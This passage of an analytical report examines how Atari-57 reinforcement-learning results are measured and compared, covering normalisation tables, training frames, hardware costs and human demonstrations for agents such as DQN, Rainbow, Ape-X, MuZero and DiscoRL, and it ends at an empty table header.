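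Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge the world records, citing Toromanoff and colleagues, but argue that the human reference still marks "reasonable performance" across the 57 games. This is a fair defence of what Agent57 was meant to do. A modest standard on each game is a sensible way to test whether one method can learn to play every game competently, and MuZero's failures show that the test was not trivial. But the defence does not justify calling an agent superhuman because its median is above 100%.

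The human tester's scores are an inconsistent standard even for reasonable play. In Skiing the tester scored −4,336.9 and a perfect run scores −3,272, so the highest possible human-normalised score is about 108%. An agent needs nearly perfect play to reach 100% in Skiing, while in a typical game 100% is a small fraction of the world record.

### Starting positions, random repeats and best scores

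Two agents with the same median may also have faced different tests. Horgan and colleagues describe human starts as a harder test of generalization than no-op starts, because an agent that takes over an expert's game may encounter situations its own play would never have produced.

Switching from no-op to human starts lowers Ape-X's median by 18% (from 434% to 358%) and Rainbow's by 31% (from 223% to 153%). The choice of starts therefore also changes the relative gap between agents. Ape-X's median is 1.9 times Rainbow's with no-op starts and 2.3 times with human starts.

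Varying the start does not fully stop agents from relying on memorised moves, because the emulator is still deterministic once play begins. Machado and colleagues therefore recommended sticky actions, where the emulator has a set chance, usually 25%, of repeating the previous action at each step. When they tried this, the score of a method that relied on memorised sequences fell sharply, while DQN's did not.

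Machado and colleagues also recommended training until the game is over and always offering all 18 joystick actions. Both recommendations take away help from the agent. Many researchers end a training game as soon as the agent loses its first life, which teaches it to avoid dying, and many give it only the actions that have an effect in that game.

Toromanoff and colleagues measured what these changes do to Rainbow. On the record scale, its median fell from 4.20% under the original conditions to 2.61% with sticky actions, full-length games and all 18 actions. That drop of 1.59 points is nearly as large as the gain from DQN (2015) to Rainbow (2017), which is about 1.8 points when both train under the same rules.

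Researchers also choose which moment of training to report. Many have reported an agent's best score from any point in training, which overstates how well it plays. Suppose an agent's true score stays at 100%, and its developers test it 20 times during training, each time with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points. The highest of the 20 results will be about 119% on average. Averaging several runs before taking the highest score, as Agent57's developers did, reduces the error but does not remove it. Machado and colleagues recommended averaging consecutive training games at points fixed in advance, and SABER follows this recommendation.

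Software faults can also distort scores. In Asterix, the score counter resets to zero at one million. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent played almost perfectly while its recorded score varied randomly between zero and a million, so a weaker agent could have recorded a higher one.

### Two tables of human scores

The last source of disagreement is the reference score itself. Researchers still use at least two tables of human results. The one that Aitchison and colleagues reprint, taken from the Agent57 paper, gives 7,127.7 points for a human playing Alien. Fiskus and Shaham (2025), in *Turning Sand to Gold*, a paper on reusing data that agents normally throw away, list 6,371.3. Suppose an agent scores 20,000 points in Alien, and random play scores 227.8:

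(20,000 − 227.8) / (7,127.7 − 227.8) = 19,772.2 / 6,899.9 = 287%

(20,000 − 227.8) / (6,371.3 − 227.8) = 19,772.2 / 6,143.5 = 322%

The agent gains 35 points without playing any better. Fiskus and Shaham's human score is lower than the other table's in 47 of the 57 games, including Alien, and the same in the remaining ten, so their table will usually make an agent look stronger.

Both tables seem to come from Wang and colleagues, whom Fiskus and Shaham credit. The tables probably differ because Wang and colleagues tested agents under both no-op starts and human starts, with a separate set of human scores for each.

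The choice of table matters even more in Video Pinball. Fiskus and Shaham list 20,452 points for random play and 15,641.1 for the human, so the bottom of the fraction is negative and a better agent gets a lower percentage. An agent with 100,000 points would score −1,653% on their table and 566% on the one that Aitchison and colleagues use. To avoid such results, Fiskus and Shaham leave out any game where the top or bottom of the fraction is not positive, so their human-normalised average covers fewer than 57 games.

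## How much of the rise came from more game experience?

Dorner estimates that more game experience accounted for about half of the rise from 2015 to 2020. He compared how fast the best median score rose overall with how fast it rose among agents limited to 200 million frames per game. Each rate is based on only a few results, though, and other reasonable ways of calculating the share give anything from a sixth to two thirds.

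### Where the data came from

Dorner collected scores from papers rather than training agents himself, because published results in reinforcement learning are hard to reproduce. He started with the papers he knew, then went through the top 30 Google Scholar results among papers that cited the benchmark or its first major application, with extra searches for work since 2019 and since 2020. He added any comparable results that these papers cited, and repeated this until he found nothing new. He used median scores under no-op starts and dated each result by the first version of the paper that contained it, usually a preprint.

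This gave him two records: the best median of any agent and the best median with 200 million frames per game. He fitted an exponential curve to each, using only the dates when the record rose.

Dorner needed training curves, which plot the median against the number of frames played so far, because a final median does not show how quickly an agent learned. He found usable curves for 13 agents, seven of them in the paper that introduced Rainbow. From each curve he read the number of frames at which the agent first reached a given median, estimating between points where the chart was too coarse.

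### Growth in frames per game

DQN trained on 200 million frames per game in February 2015, and Agent57 trained on 90 billion in March 2020. That is a 450-fold increase, or 8.8 doublings in 61 months, so the largest training runs doubled their frames about every seven months. Fast emulators and running many copies of the game in parallel kept training time from also growing.

Among the record holders, nearly all the growth in the number of frames used came in one step, with Ape-X. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced MuZero, lists the frames used by earlier agents. UNREAL used 250 million in 2016, barely more than DQN. Ape-X then used 22.8 billion, R2D2 37.5 billion and MuZero 20 billion. Between Ape-X and MuZero, the record median rose from 434% to 2,041% while the number of frames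 fell slightly. Agent57 used the most frames but did not set a record for the median.

### How Dorner arrived at "half"

The best median of any agent doubled about every 12 months. With 200 million frames per game, it doubled about every 23 months. If two causes each multiply the score at a steady rate, their growth rates add, so the contribution of extra frames is whatever is left over:

1/12 = 1/23 + 1/x, which gives x ≈ 25 months

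Extra frames alone would then have doubled the median about every 25 months, accounting for 12/25, or 48%, of the total growth rate. Over five years the median would rise 32-fold, which is a 6.1-fold rise at a fixed number of frames multiplied by a 5.2-fold rise from using more frames. Dorner attributes the 6.1-fold rise to better algorithms and more compute, through larger networks or more training passes over the same frames.

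If frames double every seven months and the extra frames alone double the median every 25 months, doubling the median takes about twelve times as much play. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two versions of MuZero, which allow a rough check. The main version scored 2,041% with 20 billion frames, and MuZero Reanalyse scored 731% with 200 million. (The 1,006% given earlier for MuZero Reanalyse is a later result.) The main version had a hundred times as much play and a median 2.8 times as high, while Dorner's rates would predict about 3.6 times. The two figures are close enough to make his estimate believable, but the comparison isn't a clean test, because both versions trained for a million steps and the one with less play had to learn more from each frame.

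### Why the share is uncertain

Dorner warns that the slopes are fairly uncertain, especially the one for unlimited frames, because few results raised the record. One of those results probably came from UNREAL, which was tuned separately for each game.

A single agent can change the estimated share of the rise that came from extra play a good deal. From the first median to the last, the score rose 25.8-fold, from DQN's 79% to MuZero's 2,041%. Before MuZero Reanalyse, the best median with 200 million frames was LASER's 431%. Measured in doublings, the rise from 79% to 431% is 52% of the total rise, which leaves 48% for extra play, the same as Dorner's estimate. MuZero Reanalyse appeared about two months after LASER, and using its median of 731% instead of LASER's lowers the share for extra play to 32%.

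The share of the rise credited to extra play depends just as much on the choice of scale. Counting in doublings treats a rise from 79% to 158% as equal to one from 1,000% to 2,000%. In percentage points, the record rose by 1,962, of which 652 were achievable at 200 million frames, so this scale credits extra play with 67% of the rise. Neither scale is obviously right. Dorner himself doubts that twice the score means twice the performance in any useful sense.

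Even more data on scores would not settle how much of the rise came from extra frames, because frames and algorithms changed together and each may be worth little without the other. Based on DQN's training curve, Dorner thinks it is unclear whether billions of frames would have improved DQN at all. If they would not have, going from 200 million to 20 billion frames in 2015 would have added nothing, while the same step in 2019 multiplied MuZero's median by 2.8. The credit due to extra frames therefore depends on whether we assume they came before or after the new algorithms.

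One way to deal with this is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes how Erdil and Besiroglu used it for image recognition and attributed 25% to 70% of the gains to algorithms. For Atari, if DQN gained nothing from more frames, the share of the rise that came from more frames is 0% in one order and 32% in the other, which averages to 16%.

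| Way of counting | Share from extra play |
|---|---|
| Dorner's fitted growth rates | 48% |
| First and last medians, in doublings | 32% |
| First and last medians, in percentage points | 67% |
| Shapley value, if DQN gains nothing from more frames | 16% |

The last three rows all use the same three medians, and they differ only in the method of accounting and the assumption about DQN.

Even at 200 million frames, some of the progress came from more compute rather than better ideas, because a limit on frames does not limit the computation spent on each one. The versions of DQN that make up most of the early part of the curve all used networks of the same size. MuZero has a much larger network and runs 50 simulations with its learned model each time it chooses a move.

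The same problem has since come up with language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured gains from better algorithms depend on how much compute developers use, so growth in compute may explain progress that earlier studies credited to new ideas. Similarly, Ape-X's design helps only when the agent has a lot of game experience, so it is hard to say whether its median score of 434% came from the design or from the 22.8 billion frames of training.

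### Frames needed to reach a fixed score

Dorner's other measure avoids the problem of scale. He picked a median that an early agent had reached and asked how many frames later agents needed to match it. Sample efficiency is then

sample efficiency = 1 / (frames needed to reach the chosen median)

An agent that reaches the same median score in half as many frames is twice as efficient, regardless of how much improvement a percentage point represents. *Rainbow* (2017) reports that its agent matched DQN's best median after 7 million frames. If DQN needed its full 200 million frames to reach that score, Rainbow was about 29 times as efficient.

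For this measure Dorner fitted the record differently. Each time a new paper appeared, he marked the best efficiency achieved so far, whether or not that paper had improved it, and fitted an exponential to all the marks. Long periods without progress then pull the curve down, as they should. He also tried fitting only the improvements, and fitting the record as a continuous line up to August 2020, when his data collection ended:

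| Median to match | Main fit | Improvements only | Continuous to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 months | 8.2 months | 12.2 months |
| Double DQN | 9.9 months | 6.5 months | 12.8 months |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 months | 14 months | 17 months |
| C51 | 17.8 months | 1.2 months | 42.6 months |

The main estimates of the doubling time, rounded, are 11, 10, 15 and 18 months. Over five years, the number of frames needed would fall to about a 44th with a doubling every 11 months, and to about a tenth with a doubling every 18 months.

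The first three rows are fairly stable across the fits. The C51 row is not, because the record for that level changed only once in three years. A fit through the improvements alone includes one quick gain and nothing afterwards, while the continuous fit also includes the years without a new record. The 18 months in the main column is a compromise between the two extremes. It is weak evidence that progress was slower at higher scores, and the Dueling DQN row is better evidence.

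Dorner also examined simulated robots. The average doubling time for efficiency was five months for robots that had to learn from images and 11 months for those that received exact positions and speeds. On a single task, controlling a one-legged hopping robot, efficiency doubled every 24 months at the lower target score and every eight months at the higher one.

### The pause in 2016

The exponential curves smooth over the long pause between the 2015 agents and C51. Dorner also plotted the Pareto front (the results that no other result beats on both median score and frames used), which hardly moved during 2016.

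He suggests that researchers had used up most of the easy improvements in 2015 and needed a new idea to find more. C51's use of distributions may have been that idea, since several improvements on it followed within months. But the idea faded quickly, and after mid-2018 the leading agents mostly used other methods.

In 2018 and 2019, the best median score for a given amount of game experience rose mainly among agents trained on far more frames than earlier agents. In 2019 it also rose among agents trained on very little play, but two of those results came from Rainbow, a two-year-old agent, with new settings.

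### Weaknesses in the training curves

Rainbow's late improvement points to the most serious weakness in the efficiency estimates, which is that most developers had not been trying to use fewer frames. Emulated frames are easy to generate, so developers usually try to reduce computing time instead, as gwern (2021) explains in *EfficientZero*. When researchers retuned Rainbow for very short training, mainly by updating its network more often for each frame, its efficiency on a subset of the games rose more than tenfold. In one case this took 32 times as much compute per frame.

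Dorner had no way to retune the older agents. If researchers began to care more about saving frames over the period, his curves would count that change of aim as technical progress. A comparison of Ape-X and LASER shows how large the error could be. LASER matched Ape-X's median about 18 months after the Ape-X preprint of March 2018, using 1/114 as many frames, which would imply that efficiency doubled every three months or less. But Ape-X was not designed to save frames. Dorner's curves leave it out because its developers published no suitable training curve. He also argues that if the change of aim had mattered a great deal, his fitted curves would greatly underestimate how many frames the early agents needed, and he saw no sign of that.

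The curves are noisy too. An agent's score goes up and down during training, so it may first reach a target score partly by luck. Published curves also tended to end below the final scores reported in the same papers. This gap was second largest for DQN, the starting point of the comparison, and a starting point that is too low makes later progress look faster.

Missing results could bias the estimate in either direction. Dorner could not get a training curve for MuZero, which probably makes progress look slower than it was. His searches were also more likely to find recent papers that set no record than older papers that set none. The main fit adds a data point for every paper, so this gives extra weight to the later years, and the efficiency record had not improved since 2018.

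Finally, these comparisons include only the frames from the final training run. Developers use many more while they test ideas and adjust settings, and papers often don't report them. Dorner gives an example from outside Atari, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2. Its developers kept changing the network during the original training, and a rerun with the finished design took less than a third as long.

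### Since 2020

The number of frames used for training stopped growing after Agent57. Fan argued in 2021 that researchers should aim for records within 200 million frames, and most later agents have kept to that limit. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent designed to train on that many frames within 12 hours on a desktop computer.

Muesli reached a median score of 1,077% with 200 million frames in 2021, compared with MuZero's 2,041%. Measured in doublings, the gap between them is about 20% of the rise since DQN, so extra play accounts for only about that share over the whole period. Much of the performance that required billions of frames in 2019 required far fewer two years later, so Dorner's estimate that half the rise came from more experience is best read as a description of 2015 to 2020.

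No later study appears to have repeated his decomposition for the Atari median. Newer work suggests that the measured amount of progress would depend on the choice of 200 million frames as the fixed training budget. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, found that the dueling network of 2015 outperforms C51 and two of its successors when training is very short.

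Training the same algorithm with many different amounts of game experience would measure the effect of experience directly and give a firmer answer. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) varied compute instead, in two other games, Starpilot and Craftax, and used small runs to predict the results of runs up to a hundred times larger. The predictions worked much better with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, than with average game scores. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of DQN and its successors across the 57 Atari games. Without one, we can only guess how much a 2015 algorithm would gain from billions of frames, and therefore how much of the rise came from experience.

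## How do hardware and training time change the comparison?

Ape-X had nearly twice Rainbow's median score and took half as long to train. It also played 114 times as many frames and, by a rough conversion, used 38 times as much hardware. Training times kept falling over the next two years while the amount of hardware used for each score grew. Published comparisons also leave out some large amounts of computation, such as the runs developers used to find good settings.

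### How Ape-X separates acting from learning

Ape-X uses 360 actors to play and one separate learner to train the network, so neither job has to wait for the other. In Horgan and colleagues' setup, each actor runs on one CPU core (a general-purpose processor), plays about 139 frames a second, and sends its transitions to the shared memory in batches of 50. The memory keeps about two million transitions and discards the oldest, so its contents are completely replaced in under three minutes. The learner runs on a GPU, a graphics processor suited to neural networks, and updates the network 19 times a second, using 512 transitions each time.

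In some earlier systems, the machines exchanged proposed adjustments to the neural network. They needed fast connections because these adjustments go out of date quickly as the network changes. Ape-X's actors send the learner recorded play, which stays useful for longer, so the actors and learner could run in different data centres.

This design also let Horgan and colleagues test how much extra experience helps. They trained Ape-X for 35 hours on six games with 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 actors. Scores rose consistently with the number of actors, although the learner made the same number of updates each time. At the speeds they report, eight actors would play about 150 million frames in 35 hours, and 256 actors would play about 4.7 billion.

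More actors also refresh the memory faster, so the learner sees more recent play. To check whether this explained the gain, Horgan and colleagues had 32 actors add every transition to the memory eight times, which refreshes it as fast as 256 actors do. Scores were still lower than with 256 actors. Restricting the actors to six exploration rates made results only slightly worse. Horgan and colleagues concluded that most of the gain came from additional experience, which helps the agent explore and keeps it from overfitting to a small sample of play.

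The experiment is good evidence that Ape-X benefits from more play, but the benefit may be smaller than the results suggest. With eight actors, the learner used each transition about 35 times on average, compared with about once for 256 actors. A developer with only eight actors would probably slow the learner down or change its settings, which could narrow the gap.

### Three ways to compare Ape-X with Rainbow

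For each game, Ape-X used 376 CPU cores and one GPU for five days, while Rainbow used one GPU for ten days. Adding up Ape-X's hardware requires an exchange rate between cores and GPUs. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, treated 36 GPUs as equal to 180 CPUs, or one GPU as equal to five CPUs. If each core counts as one CPU, the totals are:

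Ape-X: (376 / 5 + 1) × 5 days = 381 GPU-days

Rainbow: 1 × 10 days = 10 GPU-days

| | Ape-X | Rainbow | Ape-X relative to Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, no-op starts | 434% | 223% | 1.9 times |
| Frames per game | 22.8 billion | 200 million | 114 times |
| Training time per game | 5 days | 10 days | 0.5 times |
| Hardware per game | 381 GPU-days | 10 GPU-days | 38 times |

The frame ratio matters most where experience is hard to collect, as it is for a robot that wears out while it practises. Horgan and colleagues acknowledge that Ape-X isn't directly suited to such problems. A researcher can use the time ratio to judge how long a result will take.

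Training Ape-X on all 57 games takes about 107,000 core-days, or 290 years on a single core, plus 285 GPU-days. This is why Bellemare told Brundage that comparing Ape-X with earlier agents partly measures the resources available to researchers.

None of the three ratios shows which agent has the better learning method. Testing that would require giving both agents the same resources, and at Rainbow's speed, training on 22.8 billion frames would take 1,140 days per game.

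The figure of 38 depends heavily on the exchange rate. If one GPU is worth k cores, Ape-X used 0.5 + 188/k times as much hardware as Rainbow:

| Cores equal to one GPU | Ape-X's GPU-days per game | Multiple of Rainbow's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,885 | 189 |
| 5 | 381 | 38 |
| 20 | 99 | 10 |
| 50 | 43 | 4 |

The rate of five cores per GPU is questionable. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give it for CPUs, and one CPU chip usually contains several cores. If they meant whole chips, a GPU is worth many more than five cores and the multiple is much smaller than 38. They also used the rate to compare versions of the Go program AlphaGo, which does a different mix of calculations from an Atari agent. Still, Ape-X would have used less hardware than Rainbow only if a GPU were worth more than 376 cores.

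Even GPU-days measure computation only roughly, because one GPU can do much more work in a day than another. Ape-X's learner made 8.64 million updates with 512 transitions each, so it processed about 4.4 billion transitions in five days. DQN stored 50 million transitions during training and used each about eight times, so it processed about 400 million in nine and a half days. Ape-X's single GPU processed 11 times as many transitions in about half the time, partly because it used large batches and other processors played the games.

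The choice between frames and time also matters for Ape-X, which tends to look slow on a chart of score against frames and fast on one of score against time. It plays 200 million frames in a little over an hour, but by then its learner has processed only about 39 million transitions, a tenth of what DQN processes over the same number of frames. Horgan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the speeds of both acting and learning.

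### Shorter training on more hardware

The next record holders also trained faster by using more hardware:

| Agent | Frames per game | Training time | Hardware per game | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 9.5 days | 1 GPU | 240 |
| Rainbow (2017) | 200 million | 10 days | 1 GPU | 230 |
| Ape-X (2017) | 22.8 billion | 5 days | 376 cores, 1 GPU | 53,000 |
| R2D2 (2018) | 37.5 billion | 5 days | Hundreds of cores, 1 GPU | 87,000 |
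| MuZero (2019) | 20 billion | 12 hours | 40 TPUs | 460,000 |
| MuZero Reanalyse (2019) | 200 million | 12 hours | 40 TPUs | 4,600 |

The last column is the number of frames divided by the training time. By Dorner's calculation, MuZero processed frames 1,900 times as fast as DQN, because it played 100 times as many in about a nineteenth of the time.

MuZero ran on TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. For each game, Schrittwieser and colleagues used eight TPUs to train the network and 32 to play. Playing takes so much hardware because MuZero runs 50 simulations per move, and each one needs further network calculations.

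Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count a second-generation TPU as 36 GPUs. MuZero used the third generation, but at the same rate its training comes to 40 × 36 × 0.5 days = 720 GPU-days per game, about 76 times DQN's 9.5. This estimate is even less certain than the one for Ape-X, because it relies on a single conversion rate for all of MuZero's hardware. But MuZero still used more hardware than DQN unless that rate is at least 76 times too high.

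MuZero Reanalyse also trained for 12 hours. It made as many updates as MuZero from far less play by drawing an average of two training samples from each stored position, compared with MuZero's 0.1. At the exchange rate above, it used 72 times as much hardware as Rainbow. A chart limited to 200 million frames makes their budgets look equal when it shows MuZero Reanalyse's 731% beside Rainbow's 223%.

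The simulations matter more during training than afterwards. Once trained, MuZero played well even with one simulation per move, and its mean score stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move. Using more simulations during training improved what the network learned, at least in Ms. Pac-Man. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on that game with only six simulations per move, it still learned to play effectively, but training with more gave much higher scores.

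### Costs missing from the comparisons

Many papers on Atari agents give too little information for even these rough estimates. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found full information about computation for only three of the 20 sets of results they checked. For the others, they had to estimate the computation from the type of method, the training set-up or comparisons in later papers.

The figures that papers do report usually cover only the final training run. This can leave out a lot, as it does for UNREAL, which has a median of 331%. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) describes UNREAL, which gives an existing agent, A3C, extra tasks to learn from the same play. For example, it learns to change the pixels in each part of the screen and to predict the next reward from three recent images. These tasks help it learn useful features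 of a game even when points are rare.

UNREAL is usually listed with 250 million frames per game and 16 CPU cores. But Jaderberg and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings on every game. If each run used 250 million frames, the search took 12.5 billion frames per game, more than half as many as Ape-X's final run. Choosing settings separately for each game raises the score, both because it adapts the method to the game and because, with 50 attempts, some of the best results will be partly luck. We therefore can't tell from the 331% score how much the extra tasks contributed.

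Ape-X used the same settings on every game. Dorner groups it with UNREAL as an agent with separately tuned settings, but Horgan and colleagues state that they did no game-by-game tuning. They did try five batch sizes and several learning rates, and found that larger batches helped considerably when there were many actors. They don't report how many trial runs they did or how many frames those runs used, so 22.8 billion frames per game is a lower limit on the total.

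Repeated runs also add to the total computation. Agent57's score is an average of six runs, so at 90 billion frames per run, it required up to 540 billion frames per game. Schrittwieser and colleagues checked MuZero's consistency by training it ten times on each of five games. If those 50 runs were full length, they took nearly as much computation as training it once on all 57 games. Repetition makes a result more trustworthy, but a comparison that counts one run per game leaves out the computation used by the others.

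For A3C, even the number of frames in the final run is uncertain. Horgan and colleagues list four days of training on 16 cores but leave the frame count blank. Brundage needed the number to judge whether newer agents learned more efficiently, so he asked Bellemare. Bellemare first assumed 320 million frames, then revised his estimate to about a billion after comparing A3C's published mean score with a learning curve in the UNREAL paper.

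Bellemare considered the higher estimate of a billion frames plausible because it worked out at 180 frames a second. That is the speed of each core, since a billion frames in four days is about 2,900 a second across all 16. The lower estimate of 320 million would mean about 58 frames a second per core. Bellemare's reading of Rainbow's learning curve suggested that Rainbow matched A3C's score with 7% to 8% as many frames, if A3C had used 320 million. If A3C used a billion, the share is about 2.4%.

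### The cost of discovering DiscoRL

Researchers wrote the learning rules of all the agents above by hand, working out how each network should change in response to experience. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, introduced DiscoRL, which replaces the handwritten rule with a second neural network. This network starts with random weights, so the rule is useless at first. A large population of agents uses it to learn, each in its own game. The system then estimates how changing the rule would have affected the agents' performance and adjusts the rule to improve it. After many rounds, researchers can freeze the rule and use it to train new agents from scratch.

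Oh and colleagues discovered one version, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, on those games plus two more collections. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, reports game steps for Disco57 and hardware time for Disco103. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total. This equals three standard training runs on every game if a step is one frame, or twelve if a step is four frames. Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, which is 122,880 core-hours, or about 14 years on a single core.

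Training MuZero once on all 57 games took about 27,000 TPU-hours. If Schrittwieser and colleagues counted chips rather than cores, that is up to 55,000 core-hours, because each third-generation TPU chip has two cores. Discovering Disco103 took 2 to 4.5 times as much hardware time as a full set of MuZero runs, not including the time needed to train a new agent with the finished rule.

A new agent trained with the Disco57 rule starts with no experience, but the rule itself was discovered using billions of steps in the same 57 games. Comparing only the agent's own frames with Rainbow's would leave out that earlier experience. Oh et al. also tested their rules on games not used to discover them, which is a better check of whether the rules work more widely.

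*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) treats the cost of discovering a rule and the cost of testing a released one as separate quantities. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues make a similar distinction between the one-off cost of developing a system and the cost of each use:

total cost = development cost + sum of the costs of each use

The more often people use a rule, the less computing its development adds per use. If researchers train 1,000 agents with Disco103, each agent's share of the discovery is about 123 core-hours, and with 10,000 agents it is about 12. Oh and colleagues have released Disco103, so others can train agents with it without repeating the discovery. An estimate of the resources needed to make progress should include the discovery, but it should then also include the years of experiments behind handwritten rules such as Rainbow's, which nobody has added up.

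Smaller discovery runs have not yet produced a competitive rule. Gaspard ran a small version of the process on eight GPUs, for 616 GPU-hours in total, using simple games generated by random neural networks. The resulting rule trained better agents than the random rule it started from, but their average scores were below DQN's on all six ordinary tasks, four of them Atari games. Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six, Q*bert and Seaquest. The agents in this test were much smaller than the ones Oh and colleagues trained and received the console's memory contents instead of images, so the results are weak evidence of how Disco103 performs at full size.

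## What difference do human demonstrations and other human help make?

Recordings of human play have helped agents score well on a few games where they had otherwise earned almost nothing. They have helped much less with the median, which doesn't depend on how badly an agent does on its worst games. No agent that set a record median learned from demonstrations. Developers tested the agents that did learn from them on at most 42 games, so those agents have no Atari-57 median.

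### Why trial and error fails on some games

An agent that learns by trial and error has to earn some points by chance before it can learn what earned them. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of keys, traps and underground chambers, the first points come from a key in the first room. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, split the route to the key into five parts and multiply the chances of getting through each one:

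P(key) = P(down ladder 1) × P(down rope) × P(down ladder 2) × P(jump over skull) × P(up ladder 3)

If random moves got through each of the five parts one time in ten, they would reach the key once in 100,000 attempts. Salimans and Chen report that random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps, or about nine hours of play if a step lasts four frames. Each further obstacle before a reward multiplies the wait.

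Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, write that reaching the key takes about 100 actions. With 18 actions available at each step, there are 18^100 possible sequences (printed in the paper as 100^18), or roughly 10^125. Random play succeeds as often as it does only because a great many of those sequences lead to the key.

In Pitfall!, a jungle game, the rewards are also misleading. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) count only 32 rewards across 255 rooms, while many ordinary actions lose a few points. Agents learn to avoid these losses by standing still or pacing near the start. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) points out that some rewards in Private Eye are worth 10 points and others 25,000, but DQN can't tell them apart because it caps rewards.

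More play alone does not solve the problem. Ape-X trained on 22.8 billion frames per game and scored 2,500 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human reference score is 4,753. It scored about zero on Pitfall! and 50 on Private Eye.

### Learning from recorded play

A recording of someone reaching the key gives the agent its first reward, which it would otherwise have to find by chance. Hester and colleagues used this idea in an agent called Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD). They had a person play each of 42 games between three and twelve times, then trained the agent on the recordings before it played any games itself.

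The recordings contain only the actions the person took, so the network has no evidence about the others and may overestimate them. DQfD corrects for this with a penalty:

penalty = max over all actions a of [Q(a) + m(a)] − Q(person's action)

Here Q(a) is the network's estimate for action a, and m(a) is 0 for the person's action and 0.8 for any other. The penalty is zero when the estimate for the person's action is at least 0.8 higher than the estimate for every other action. When the agent starts to play, it adds its own transitions to the memory but never deletes the human ones. On Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, it replayed the human transitions increasingly often as training went on.

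The amount of human play was small, ranging from 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game, or 6 to 84 minutes if a transition covers four frames. The total for all 42 games is about 17 hours.

Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with a version of Prioritized Dueling that had no demonstrations. DQfD scored 42,457 to the other agent's 154 on Private Eye, and 4,638 to 0.1 on Montezuma's Revenge. On most games, though, the demonstrations gave DQfD only an early lead. It did better over the first million steps on 41 of the 42 games, and the other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up, but when each agent is judged by its best stretch of training, DQfD is ahead on only 20.

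An agent trained only to imitate the human player, without any trial and error, did worse than DQfD on 39 of 42 games. Two of the three exceptions were Pitfall! and Private Eye.

In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) combined DQfD with Ape-X and tested the result, Ape-X DQfD, on the same 42 games. A quarter of each training batch came from human play. They also stopped limiting the size of rewards and raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999.

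| Agent | Games at or above the human reference (of 42) | Median over 42 games |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 32 | 231% |
| DQfD | 25 | 113% |
| Ape-X | 31 | 421% |
| Ape-X DQfD, standard network | 39 | 339% |
| Ape-X DQfD, larger network | 40 | 702% |

With the standard network, Ape-X DQfD reached the human reference on eight more games than Ape-X, but its median was lower. The larger network doubled its median to 702%. Pohlen and colleagues give no results for Ape-X with the larger network and no demonstrations, so it is unknown how much the demonstrations contributed to that score.

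Pohlen and colleagues retrained the standard version without demonstrations on six games. Scores fell sharply on games where rewards are rare, but on Seaquest, where random moves are enough to find points, the agent did at least as well without demonstrations. They also tried keeping the demonstrations in memory but removing the penalty for departing from the person's actions, which made little difference. The agent seems to have benefited mainly from seeing where the rewards were, and much less from copying the person's moves.

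The 702% can easily be mistaken for a 57-game median. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2019) lists it in a table of 57-game medians, just below Ape-X's 434%, with an asterisk because it covers only 42 games. Anyone who plotted the number with the 57-game medians and left out the asterisk would show a misleading 62% jump over Ape-X.

### Videos and a single recording

DQfD needs recordings made in the agent's own emulator, with every action and reward logged. Aytar and colleagues wanted to use ordinary YouTube videos, which differ in colour, size and cropping and don't show which buttons the player pressed. They chose four or five videos, 3 to 10 minutes long, for each of three games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye.

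They first trained a network to guess how far apart in time two images from a video were, and how far apart in time an image and a snippet of sound were. The sound helps because the games make distinctive noises when the player jumps or picks something up. To do well at these tasks, the network has to represent what is happening in the game and ignore how the video looks. The researchers then placed a checkpoint at every 16th frame of one video per game. The agent received a reward of 0.5 each time its screen matched the next checkpoint closely enough, which guided it through the long stretches without points.

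The YouTube agent beat the human reference on all three games, even when Aytar and colleagues removed the games' own scores from its training. Without those scores in training, its average on Montezuma's Revenge fell from 58,175 to 37,233.

Salimans and Chen used a single recording of Montezuma's Revenge to set the agent's starting points, rather than training it to copy the recording. They first started the agent near the end, where it needed only a few correct moves to earn a reward. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched the recorded score from that point, they moved the start a little earlier, and repeated this until the agent was playing from the beginning.

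To see why this helps so much, suppose an agent must make N correct choices in a row between two actions, and one mistake ends the attempt. Starting from the beginning, it needs about 2^N random steps to find the reward. Working backwards, it learns one choice at a time, and the number of steps grows only as N². For 20 choices, that is roughly 400 steps compared with a million.

Salimans and Chen, who were novices at the game, recorded about 15 minutes of play that reached 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. Their agent scored 74,500, partly by picking up diamonds they had missed. When they tested it with sticky actions, its average score dropped to about 10,000, so it still depended heavily on precise moves. The method also worked much less well on Pitfall! and Gravitar.

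| Agent | Human help per game | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
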